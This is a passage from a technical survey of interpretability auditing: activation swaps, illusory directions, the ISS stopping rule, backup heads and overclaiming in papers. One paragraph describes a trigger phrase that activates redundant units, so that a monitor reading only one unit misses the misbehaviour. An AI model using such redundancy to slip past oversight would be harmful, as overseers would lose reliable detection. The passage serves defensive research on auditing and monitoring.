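|---|---|---|---|
| Any one unit, any base and source | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Units 1 and 2, base 2, source 5 | reject | accept | reject |
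| Units 1 and 2, base 5, source 2 | reject | reject | accept |

If the base is between 4 and 6, all five units are on, and turning one off still leaves four. Otherwise, at most two are on, and turning on another isn't enough to change the output. All three explanations therefore have perfect IIA on single-unit swaps, but two joint swaps separate them.

In GPT-2, removing one edge of Chen and colleagues' three-edge chain likewise did little damage, but removing two did a lot. Backup components can also hide the effect of a single ablation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on components that are normally dormant but become active when another component is ablated. The ablated component may then seem unimportant even though the model used it in the ordinary run. To see its contribution, the auditor has to disable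 the backup at the same time.

It is hard to know which parts to combine. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. An auditor who finds no effect from any single head has ruled out only explanations in which one head is indispensable.

### Patching one path

An ordinary swap changes a value for every later component that reads it, while path-specific patching changes it for only some of them. Path-specific patching can therefore separate explanations in which the same information travels along different routes.

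Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and z, and always outputs z. One unit, h, copies x. Two later units compute a = h + z and b = h, and the output is a − b. A rival explanation is that nothing reads h. If x = 2 and z = 5, changing h to 7 gives a = 12 and b = 7, so the output is still 5, as it would be if nothing read h. If only a receives the new value of h, b remains 2 and the output becomes 10, which refutes the rival explanation. Replacing a with its value from another input could also refute it, but that value would also depend on the other input's z.

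A deep network has far too many paths to test them all, so the auditor has to choose which to test. The meaning of the result is also debatable, because the patch proves that a and b both read h, but the network's output never depends on x in an ordinary run.

### Values that no input produces

An auditor can also set activations to values that never occur naturally. In the equality network, u₁ and u₂ are never both positive. A second layer that used |u₁ − u₂| instead of u₁ + u₂ would therefore give the same answers for every input and every swap of the whole left group. Setting both units to 1 separates the two versions when x₃ = x₄. The sum is 2, so the original outputs False, but the absolute difference is 0, so the other version outputs True.

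This distinction matters to someone who plans to edit the activations or retrain part of the network, but an auditor who only wants to predict the network's answers to ordinary inputs can ignore it.

### Three tests that pass different explanations

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, is an alternative test to IIA. It uses only swaps that leave every value in the explanation unchanged. If the explanation is right, these swaps should also leave the network's average output or score unchanged.

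Locally consistent abstractions explicitly translate activations into the explanation's values. The researcher checks one computational step at a time, ignoring effects on later steps. Each check again requires that the result be the same whether the translation happens before or after the step.

"Both equalities" passes all three tests in the small equality network. The following explanations don't.

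| Explanation | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group of units stores all four objects, and the answer comes from the left group's copy | fails | passes | fails |
| Only one of two averaged copies of the left group matters | fails | fails | passes |
| An extra variable for x₁ = x₃ sits in an unused unit that is always 0 | passes | passes | fails |

In the first row, causal scrubbing can only swap in activations from an identical input, because any other swap would change a value in the explanation. These swaps leave the network's output unchanged, so the test can't reveal an error. Copying the left group from (2, 1, 3, 3) into (1, 1, 3, 2) refutes the explanation, which predicts the source's answer, False, when the network outputs True. The explanation also fails the local test because the left units don't contain enough information to recover four objects.

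The second row assumes a version of the network with a duplicate left group. In ordinary runs the two copies agree, so an explanation that names only one of them is correct at every local step. Changing the copies separately shows that the explanation omits one.

The third explanation includes a made-up variable that has no effect on the output, so tests that only compare outputs can't detect the error. The full definition of causal abstraction compares every variable, so it would rule out this explanation.

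Causal scrubbing is stricter than the other tests in that it gives each route from input to output its own copy of any shared component and can fill these copies from different runs. This tests more combinations than ordinary swaps do, but the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. The method is more lenient in another way: it compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

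The equivalence class therefore depends on the test as well as on the network. Requiring an explanation to pass all three tests would give the smallest class, but an auditor doesn't always need the smallest class. An explanation that leaves out a spare copy of a mechanism may be enough to understand how the network gets its answer, but not to disable the mechanism.

### Can an intervention create a mechanism?

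So far we have assumed that an intervention reveals something the network already does. Makelov and colleagues argue that swapping a learned direction can instead create the effect that it seems to reveal. Their example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

The third unit carries x to the output. The first also contains x but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Suppose DAS returns the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, swapping along this direction changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

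Neither the disconnected unit nor the dormant unit contributes to the output in an ordinary run. The swap gets its information from the disconnected unit and its effect from the dormant one, yet it gives exactly the result we would expect if the direction carried x.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same phenomenon in GPT-2 small, using the task about John, Mary and the drink. They trained DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in the layer 8 MLP block, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. They also trained it to find one in the residual stream after that layer, the running total to which all components add their outputs. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference disappears on average, and above 100% it reverses.

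| What the swap replaced | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the direction's connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

In the residual stream, the connected part, which three attention heads known to use the signal can read, produces most of the effect by itself. In the MLP block, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and replacing the whole block has a small effect opposite to that of the learned direction. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This is strong evidence that a successful swap doesn't require a mechanism the network learned.

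### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and say these directions reflect how the network represents information. They point out that, in other coordinates, the copying network computes x − x + x. The suspicious direction contributes x, the perpendicular direction within h₁ and h₂ contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x. Replacing either positive term with its value from the source input makes the network output the source's value, so both directions are valid ways to control the output.

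Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this small network, but they argue that in a real model such a change of coordinates would mix separate components. They also find it implausible that every MLP block between two communicating components contains two mechanisms that cancel out. Their result with random weights supports this point.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. When they remove the disconnected part of the direction for h₃, which everyone agrees carries x, the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8, so just 20% of the effect remains. But this result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. The suspicious direction also gives 5 when we treat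 it the same way. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which is a slightly different problem from the one Wu and colleagues describe.

Their other main objection is that intervening on the direction in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the task right. They would treat such a low IIA as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share one signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. The objection also doesn't apply to Makelov and colleagues' results on factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, intervening on learned directions changed answers, for example from "Paris" to "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower, in MLP blocks where replacing all activations had a negligible effect.

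### Comparing a part with the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why learned directions often look more powerful than the network's own computation. It compares each learned swap with swapping the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the copying network, going from 1 to 5, the suspicious direction adds 4 and the direction perpendicular to it subtracts 4, so replacing h₁ and h₂ together changes nothing.

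Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. On a film-review task, the learned direction changed the output 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as replacing the input did in six small models. They attribute most of this excess to the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, DAS came close to that effect across fourteen models.

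Inside the networks, DAS with cross-entropy also had a larger effect than the whole-state swap in most places, including some where the whole-state swap had no significant effect. IIA can fail to reveal this problem because it only counts whether the answer changes. If the whole-state swap already changes the answer, a swap with three times the effect gets the same score.

By this standard, both directions that Makelov and colleagues learned have too strong an effect. Swapping the direction in the MLP block has an effect about 55 percentage points larger than swapping the whole state. For the direction in the residual stream, the excess is 17 points, although they consider that direction a faithful representation. An excess therefore doesn't prove that a direction is spurious, but it means the size of the effect isn't evidence for the direction. A whole-state swap with no effect is also inconclusive,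 because the result is the same whether the component does nothing or a backup takes over.

### Activations outside the normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* defines a hidden pathway as any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive in ordinary runs of a certain kind but affects behaviour under an intervention. An activation is divergent if it falls outside the range that ordinary inputs of the intended class produce. Divergent activations can be harmless, but they can also trigger hidden pathways and so undermine claims about the network's natural mechanism.

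The copying network shows why divergence alone isn't a good criterion. Its ordinary activations always have the form (x, 0, x). The suspicious swap produces (3, 2, 1), and swapping h₃ produces (1, 0, 5). Both are divergent, but the second is harmless because nothing reads h₁.

Auditors can't simply avoid divergent activations either. If a swap leaves an entire layer in the same state as some ordinary input would, and all later computation depends only on that layer, the output must match the network's output for that input. In the equality network, copying the left units from (2, 1, 3, 3) into (1, 1, 3, 2) gives the same first layer as the input (2, 1, 3, 2). This swap can't create a mechanism, but an auditor who had read the activations could have predicted its result without running it. To learn how later layers handle other combinations, the auditor has to create states that no input produces,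 which risks activating a hidden pathway.

Whether a hidden pathway belongs in the explanation depends on what the auditor wants to predict. Makelov and colleagues found that a common method for editing facts, making a small change to an MLP block's weights, is often nearly equivalent to intervening along a direction with a large disconnected part. This could explain why such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. An auditor predicting an edit's effects therefore has to include the pathway, even though it is misleading for finding where the model stores the fact.

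## Stopping an audit when all surviving abstractions agree

An auditor also has to decide when to stop intervening. It may be impossible to narrow the candidates down to one, because some of them predict the same output for every permitted intervention. Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore stop as soon as the survivors agree about every intervention up to a chosen cost, even if they still disagree about more drastic ones. Their procedure, Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), starts from all the candidates that fit the observations and repeats three steps:

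1. Find the cheapest intervention for which two survivors predict different outputs.
2. Run it on the network.
3. Drop every candidate that predicted the wrong output.

The procedure ends when no intervention with a cost of at most R separates any two surviving abstractions. If none survive, none of the original candidates was right.

The cost c(q) of an intervention q measures how far it departs from an ordinary run on an observed input, for example by the number of variables it changes. The separation cost of two candidates P and P′ is then

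$$k(P,P')=\min\{c(q): P \text{ and } P' \text{ predict different outputs under } q\}$$

The value k(P, P′) is infinite if no permitted intervention separates candidates P and P′. The two candidates are equivalent within radius r if k(P, P′) > r, so ISS stops when all surviving candidates are equivalent within radius R.

### An audit with 64 candidates

Khanzadeh and colleagues test the procedure on images of three handwritten digits, called the pointer, the left digit and the right digit. Digits from 5 to 9 count as large and the rest as small. A small pointer selects the left digit, and a large pointer selects the right digit. The correct output is 1 if the selected digit is large and 0 if it is small.

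In every image the auditor observes, large digits are red and small digits are green. The network has one binary unit for each digit, which is supposed to be on when the digit is large. But a unit might be on when the digit is red, when it is both large and red, or when it is either. The auditor has seen that each unit is on for large red digits and off for small green ones, but hasn't seen how it responds to a small red digit or a large green one. With two unknown responses for each of the three units, 2⁶ = 64 candidate abstractions fit the observations.

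Suppose the observed image has a large red pointer, a small green left digit and a large red right digit, so the output is 1. The auditor can recolour a digit or replace it with a digit of the same colour and the other size, and each counts as one change. The table shows an audit of a network whose three units all respond to colour.

| Edit | Cost | Output | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour the right digit green | 1 | 0 | 32 |
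| Swap the right digit for a small red one | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Recolour the pointer green | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Swap the pointer for a small red one | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Recolour the pointer green and the left digit red | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Recolour the pointer green and swap the left digit for a large green one | 2 | 0 | 1 |

After the first four edits, the remaining candidates differ only on the left digit. Testing that digit takes two changes, one to make the pointer select it and one to edit it. An auditor who chose R = 1 can therefore stop with four candidates left, but one who chose R = 2 must also run the last two edits.

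The audit would go differently if the pointer's unit were on for any digit that is large or red. The pointer would then select the left digit only if that digit were both small and green, so testing the left digit would take three changes. With R = 2, the audit would end after four edits and leave four candidates, three of which are wrong about the left digit. All four would predict the correct output for any edit that makes at most two changes to this image.

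### Why observation is not enough

Let the risk R_r(P, P′) be the share of permitted interventions with a cost of at most r on which P and P′ disagree. Suppose P and P′ both fit every observation. An auditor who only observes will see the same data whichever of them is true, and so will report the same candidate P̂ in both cases. Wherever P and P′ disagree, P̂ must disagree with at least one of them. The risks of P̂ in the two cases therefore add up to at least R_r(P, P′), and the larger one is at least half of that. If P* stands for the truth and V₀ for the set of candidates that fit the observations, this gives

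$$\sup_{P^*\in V_0}\mathbb{E}\,R_r(\hat P,P^*)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{P,P'\in V_0}R_r(P,P')$$

The example image allows six edits of cost 1. An explanation in which all units respond to size disagrees with one in which they all respond to colour on four of these edits. Whatever the auditor reports will therefore be wrong, on average, about at least two of the six edits for one of the two networks they describe.

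Adding images lowers this limit only if they break the correlation. The image classifiers from the previous section, which learned to read colour instead of size, had an error of 26% to 28% on edited images regardless of the number of training images. When one digit in ten had a random hue, the error fell from 28% with 100 training images to 3% with 60,000.

### What the stopping rule guarantees

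If one of the original candidates correctly predicts the result of every permitted intervention, ISS never drops it. When the procedure stops, no two survivors disagree within radius R, so they all agree with the correct candidate, and therefore with the network, within that radius. The auditor can issue this certificate without knowing which survivor is the correct candidate, because the stopping rule depends only on the survivors' predictions.

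Any other way of choosing interventions would give the same guarantee with the same stopping rule, but might cost more. Each separating intervention removes at least one candidate, so an audit that starts from a finite list always ends. An auditor who runs out of money early can still certify a smaller radius. In the example, four edits are enough to certify radius 1.

If each intervention has a yes-or-no result and the candidates form C equivalence classes at radius R, any procedure also needs at least ⌈log₂ C⌉ interventions in the worst case to reach a certificate. T results can form at most 2^T sequences, so with fewer interventions, two networks from different classes would produce the same sequence. The auditor would then issue the same certificate for both, and it would be false for one of them. This bound applies to experiments that distinguish predictions, unlike the previous section's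 bounds for causal graphs, which apply to experiments that find arrows.

The 64 candidates in the example form 52 classes at radius 2. The 16 whose pointer unit responds to either feature form only four classes, because two changes can't reveal what these candidates predict about the left digit. Since log₂ 52 is about 5.7, some networks need six interventions, the number the audit in the table used.

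Finding a low-cost separating intervention is NP-complete because it includes the problem of satisfying a logical formula. If one candidate computes the formula from its inputs and another always outputs 0, separating them means finding inputs that make the formula true. ISS goes through the interventions in order of cost.

### The experiment with eighteen networks

In their main experiment, Khanzadeh and colleagues let hue vary continuously from 0 (green) to 1 (red). Each digit's unit takes a value between −1 and 1, and the network outputs a probability. In the observed images, large digits have hues of at least 0.75 and small ones have hues of at most 0.25. These observations barely constrain how each unit responds to the hues in between, so there are infinitely many candidate abstractions. ISS stops when no permitted intervention can make two surviving abstractions' predictions differ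 by more than 0.05. It checks this with integer programming, which covers the whole set of candidates without listing them.

As with an IIA threshold, candidates that agree only to within 0.05 don't form equivalence classes, but this doesn't affect the certificate. ISS checks every pair of survivors, so if the right candidate is in the set, every survivor is within 0.05 of it.

They audited 18 networks on ten images each. Nine had learned the task from images in which hue correlated with size to different degrees. Six had units trained to respond to a known mixture of size and hue. In the other three, the output bypassed the pointer's unit. The table gives the average amount of editing per certificate for the 15 networks without a bypass, when the auditor edits only the image. Recolouring counts as the change in hue, and swapping a digit counts as 1.

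| How the auditor chooses interventions | Cost at radius 0.5 | Cost at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest one that separates survivors (ISS) | 4.0 | 22.4 |
| Random one that separates survivors | 5.3 | 28.5 |
| Random one, whether or not it separates survivors | 33.9 | 333.1 |

Most of the saving comes from skipping interventions on which the surviving abstractions already agree. Choosing the least demanding of the remaining interventions saves roughly another quarter. At radius 0.5, ISS needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify the results of about 212.

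Khanzadeh and colleagues checked the certificates by running every permitted intervention. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the original set contained the right candidate. But for 4% of the images the right candidate was missing from the set, because the researchers had estimated the limits on each unit's values from other digits, and some handwriting produced values outside those limits. In those cases, 12% of the certificates were void, meaning at least one survivor made a wrong prediction within the certified radius.

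The networks trained with hue perfectly matched to size got every ordinary test image right, but the intended explanation, in which the units respond to size, mispredicted 32% of the interventions with a cost of at most 1. These networks also needed the fewest interventions to audit, 7.6 per image, compared with 21.1 for networks trained with hue matched to size only half the time. The units in the latter networks responded to the digit's shape, and their responses varied with the handwriting, so they were harder to predict from the observations before intervening.

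They also ran the two-colour version on 50 networks, with 50 images each. At radius 2, ISS never needed more than six interventions. It made 8.6 changes per image on average. An auditor who is told the right candidate and only has to refute the others made 7.0, so a better search method could improve on ISS only slightly.

Each certificate covers only one image and the interventions near it, so an auditor who has certified ten images can't extend the result to an eleventh without a further argument. The choice of radius also depends on how much computation the auditor is willing to use. A certificate at a small radius won't cover a rare but dangerous behaviour that appears only after several simultaneous changes.

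### An error that all the candidates share

In the bypass networks, the pointer's unit responds to the pointer, but nothing later in the network uses that unit. Information about the pointer reaches the output through a separate pathway. In every candidate, the output depends on that unit, so all the candidates are wrong about the mechanism.

When the auditor could only edit images, every certificate for these networks was still correct. The candidates can describe a pointer that the network reads by its hue, and that is enough to predict how the network responds to edits. Khanzadeh and colleagues then allowed white-box interventions, which also set the pointer's unit directly. The audits ended with a void certificate 37% of the time at radius 0.5 and 97% of the time at radius 1. At the smaller radius, the auditor can move the unit by at most half its range, which is often too little to change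 any candidate's prediction.

The example image shows how this happens. Suppose that switching a unit on or off costs 1, and that the network has a bypass that responds to the pointer's colour. The first four edits give the same results as in the table. All 64 candidates predict that switching off the pointer's unit will select the left digit and change the output to 0, but the output stays at 1. This intervention would refute every candidate, but ISS never runs it because they all predict the same result.

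ISS then uses the pointer's unit to test the left digit. It can switch the unit off and either recolour the left digit red or swap it for a large green one. The network ignores the unit and keeps reporting the right digit, so the output is 1 both times. Under the candidates, these results mean that the left unit is on for small red digits and for large green ones. The second conclusion is false, since the left unit responds only to colour. The audit ends with a single survivor that is wrong about both the pointer's unit and the left digit.

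*Activized Learning* (2011) sets out the reasoning behind methods that ask for information only where the remaining candidates disagree. Where they all agree, the learner can infer the answer, because the truth is guaranteed to be one of the candidates. Without that guarantee, the learner may be wrong in exactly the cases it never checks. Adding more separating interventions doesn't help, because the candidates agree wherever they share an error.

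Statisticians have the same problem when they use a model to choose experiments. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) warns that such methods can be especially sensitive to a wrong model, because statisticians use the model both to choose which data to collect and to interpret them. In the regression simulations of *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022), adaptively chosen experiments led to worse predictions than randomly chosen ones when the assumed class of models was wrong.

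### Checking the certificate with random interventions

Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore add a validation phase. The auditor draws random permitted interventions that the search didn't use and compares the results with the surviving abstractions' predictions. A single contradiction refutes the whole set. Twenty random interventions refuted 69% of the void certificates for the bypass networks at radius 1. In the two-colour version, where every white-box certificate at radius 2 was void, twenty interventions refuted 93%.

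If the survivors are wrong on a share ρ of the permitted interventions, the probability that n random ones all miss the error is (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn). To keep this probability below β, it is enough to run

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\rho}$$

interventions. Detecting an error rate of 5% with 95% probability therefore takes 60. Twenty interventions are enough only if the error rate is at least 15%. If all the void certificates in the first experiment had the same error rate, the 31% that escaped detection would imply a rate of about 6%, and the auditor would need about 53 interventions to catch 95% of them.

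Using random interventions from the start would have refuted the candidates in 97% of the bypass audits at radius 1. But for the other 15 networks, random white-box audits cost 969 on average at that radius, compared with 20 for ISS. It makes more sense to search with separating interventions first and reserve a separate budget for random checks afterward.

An auditor could also test shared assumptions directly. If every candidate contains the same unit, the auditor can change that unit alone and see whether the output changes as they all predict. In the example, one such intervention would reveal the bypass. This test works only for assumptions the auditor has noticed, so random checks are still necessary.

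When a check refutes every survivor, the auditor next looks for better candidates. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) study classifiers grouped into a series of increasingly complex classes. They treat an example that every remaining classifier gets wrong as proof that the current class is too simple. Their algorithm then moves to the simplest class that fits all the examples seen so far. For a bypass network, the auditor could add candidates with a second route from the pointer to the output and test them against the results already collected. But nobody has a ready-made series of classes that is sure to include an arbitrary network's algorithm.

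### What an audit of a language model would need

The digit networks have one known unit for each variable, whereas a language model's variables are unknown and may be spread across many neurons. Khanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their method would first need a learned alignment. Each candidate would then combine an algorithm with an alignment map. If all the candidates used the same map, they would share any mistake in it, and ISS would miss that mistake just as it misses the bypass. The auditor would need candidates with different maps, and validation interventions that don't depend on any of those maps, such as transplanting whole layers or randomly chosen components.

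Shared errors of this kind are plausible in language models because of the backup components mentioned earlier, whose effect is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates self-repair with a small causal model. One component x copies the input u, and the output is x + f. The second component f is 0 when x equals u, and equals u otherwise. Setting x to 0 therefore leaves the output at u. Candidates that all leave out f would wrongly predict an output of 0, and an auditor who looked only for disagreements would never test this intervention.

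Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect in GPT-2 small on the task about John, Mary and the drink. Three attention heads contribute heavily to producing the right name. The right name's lead over the wrong one is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from the separate effects.

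Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when components are measured only one at a time in the intact model. An auditor who builds candidate abstractions from such measurements could leave the backup out of all of them. Gong and colleagues instead measure each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The auditor still has to know which main heads to remove.

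There is some dispute about whether backups are dormant. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many compensating components are counterweights, which oppose another component's signal even in ordinary runs. When researchers remove the signal, the opposition disappears too, which looks like a repair. To test this, the team weakened the signal in steps. A dormant backup should switch on suddenly at some point, but most of the components they examined in four language models responded in proportion to the change. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved like counterweights. If this explanation is right, auditors could include some of these components in their candidates before removing anything, because the components already influence the intact model.

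ISS also has to check every permitted intervention before it can stop. Khanzadeh and colleagues made this possible by limiting hue to eleven values and using networks whose outputs are easy to express in an integer program. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use software that proves properties of a network over a continuous range of inputs. They applied it to small image classifiers and compared it with the usual method, which tests circuits on sampled inputs. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, only 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed close to the full network under every small change to the input. Their method guaranteed this for all its circuits, but took about 50 minutes per circuit, while sampling took a fraction of a second. They say verification software is still too limited for state-of-the-art models.

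For larger models, a statistical certificate is more practical. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) estimates an explanation's average score over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, with a confidence interval that stays valid even if the auditor checks it after every run and stops early. For each possible value of the true average, the method tracks an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. The auditor rejects any value for which this happens, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval.

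This kind of certificate takes few runs. Asiaee needed 102 to certify that restoring a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small recovers at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour on the names task. But the certificate covers only the stated distribution. One simplified model of a digit classifier agreed with the original on 99% of interventions when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%. A high average also allows errors on rare interventions. A certificate from ISS would rule out those errors within its radius if the right candidate were in the set.

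A statistical certificate doesn't distinguish between explanations either. Asiaee tested five circuits for the names task, with between 3 and 13 heads, and all five passed the 90% threshold within 118 runs. Asiaee says the method doesn't address whether an abstraction captures the causal structure of interest.

Automated systems already do parts of the search in language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that keeps several hypotheses about what makes an internal feature active and designs tests to separate them. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the leading hypothesis is stable and no new counterexamples appear. This stopping rule is weaker than the one in ISS, because the leading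 hypothesis can be stable while other hypotheses still make different predictions about inputs the agent hasn't tried.

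## What a single reported abstraction leaves out, and how to report a class

Méloux and colleagues note that interpretability researchers tend to assume a behaviour has one explanation. An auditor who ends with several surviving abstractions would therefore naturally pick one and report it. A small example shows what such a report leaves out.

Suppose a network screens loan applications using the applicant's income (high or low), postcode (good or poor) and payment history. In every abstraction the auditor considers, the network approves an application exactly when an inner unit h is on and the applicant has never defaulted. In the applications on file, every high-income applicant has a good postcode and every low-income applicant has a poor one. The unit is on for the high-income applications and off for the others, and swapping its value between applications has the expected effects. Four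 abstractions fit these results and differ only in what h stands for. The table gives their predictions for applicants who have never defaulted.

| Applicant | h: income is high | h: postcode is good | h: both | h: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, good postcode (on file) | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Low income, poor postcode (on file) | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
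| High income, poor postcode | approve | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Low income, good postcode | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |

### What the reader loses

A reader of a report that names only "income is high" would conclude that a poor postcode never causes anyone to be refused a loan. The auditor has no evidence for this. If the four abstractions are equally likely, the one the auditor reports will be wrong, on average, about one of the two untested kinds of applicant. Its predictions for these applicants are no better than coin tosses, but the reader can't distinguish them from the predictions the auditor checked.

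The reader also can't see that only two edited applications, one for each untested combination, would identify the right abstraction. A regulator who reads only that h stands for income has no reason to ask for them, but would ask after seeing the whole table.

Reporting one survivor also makes it hard to combine audits. Say one auditor submits an application with a low income and a good postcode, and the network refuses it. "Income" and "both" survive, and this auditor reports "both". A second auditor submits one with a high income and a poor postcode, and the network approves it. "Income" and "either" survive, and this auditor reports "either". The two reports contradict each other, although the results are compatible. Anyone with both lists of survivors could see that only "income" is on both. Reporting one survivor can also create false agreement, because two auditors who both pick the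 simplest survivor will seem to confirm each other even if neither has tested it.

Published research may contain one such disagreement. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recounts that Chughtai et al. (2023) and Stander et al. (2024) analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that each looked valid but contradicted each other. A reader of the two papers can't easily tell whether one group made an error or each described a different surviving abstraction.

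The loss can have practical consequences if someone acts on the report. Suppose a trigger phrase in the prompt switches on two units, r₁ and r₂, and the network misbehaves if either is on. Copying r₁'s value from a run with the phrase into a run without it produces the misbehaviour, so an auditor who finds r₁ first may report it as the mechanism. But deleting r₁ won't stop the misbehaviour, because the phrase still switches on r₂. A monitor that reads only r₁ works while the two units agree, but it will miss the misbehaviour if further training or an unusual input switches on r₂ alone.

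Joshi and colleagues use this confusion as their first case study. A successful swap shows that a component is sufficient to change the output, but not that it is necessary or that it is the only such component. Chen and colleagues expect tasks in general to have several sufficient circuits, and call this the "Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis". But removing one whole circuit made GPT-2 fail, so its backup heads are better evidence that an edit can miss its target than that a task has several sufficient circuits.

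Some claims hold whichever abstraction is chosen to represent the class. In all four loan abstractions, a past default leads to refusal, and an applicant with a high income, a good postcode and no default gets the loan, so a reader could learn these facts from any one of them. If the members of a class differ only in their labels, reporting only one loses nothing. But a reader who sees one abstraction doesn't know which of its claims the others share.

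### Naming the class along with the claim

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state three things with every claim about a model's internals. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of manipulations needed to estimate it. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart using the evidence. They call an estimand identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every member of a class and different values for different classes. In the loan example, the auditor can state the effect of a past default, which is the same in all four surviving hypotheses, but not the effect of the postcode.

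Equivalence depends on what the researcher can do. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. A researcher can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but can do so with a magnet.

They also sort claims by the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. If a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows an effect under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. A counterfactual claim is about a particular run, for example that a specific change would have made the model refuse a prompt it complied with.

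Counterfactual claims are easier to test in a deterministic network than in medicine, because an auditor can run the same prompt again with one component removed, while nobody can treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. The bigger obstacle for auditors is therefore uniqueness. Even ten thousand such reruns on r₁ would provide no information about r₂.

### How papers and audits word their claims

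Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the rung of each claim's method with the rung its wording suggests. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%) used wording from a higher rung than the method. Most of these were one rung too high, typically describing an activation swap as finding "the circuit", but 12.4% of all claims were two rungs too high, such as those describing a probe result as showing what a model "encodes". Such overstatement was as common in the body of the papers as in their abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

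These figures are rough because language models did the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of judgements, with some human checking, and then seven models, including Opus, classified the same claims again. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. Alpha was 0.66 for the rung of the method but 0.56 for the rung of the wording, and all seven models agreed about the wording of only 34% of the claims. The share of claims classified as too strongly worded ranged from 34% to 66%, depending on the model.

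The result also depends on how one reads a few common verbs. The annotators' codebook classifies "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to researchers lists "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Someone who uses the word to mean "can be read from" isn't overclaiming. When Joshi and colleagues excused every claim whose excess came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47.0%. They stress that the survey measures how readers could misunderstand papers, not how often the findings are wrong. The definite article still matters to an auditor, though, because someone who writes "the circuit" asserts that the class has one member.

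Excess wording was less common in applied papers, with an average rate of 35% across seven papers, compared with 64% across sixteen papers on circuit discovery. Joshi and colleagues single out a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues, about probes for monitoring Google's language model Gemini, as an example of good wording. The paper reports where the probes work and where they fail to generalise, without saying what the model represents.

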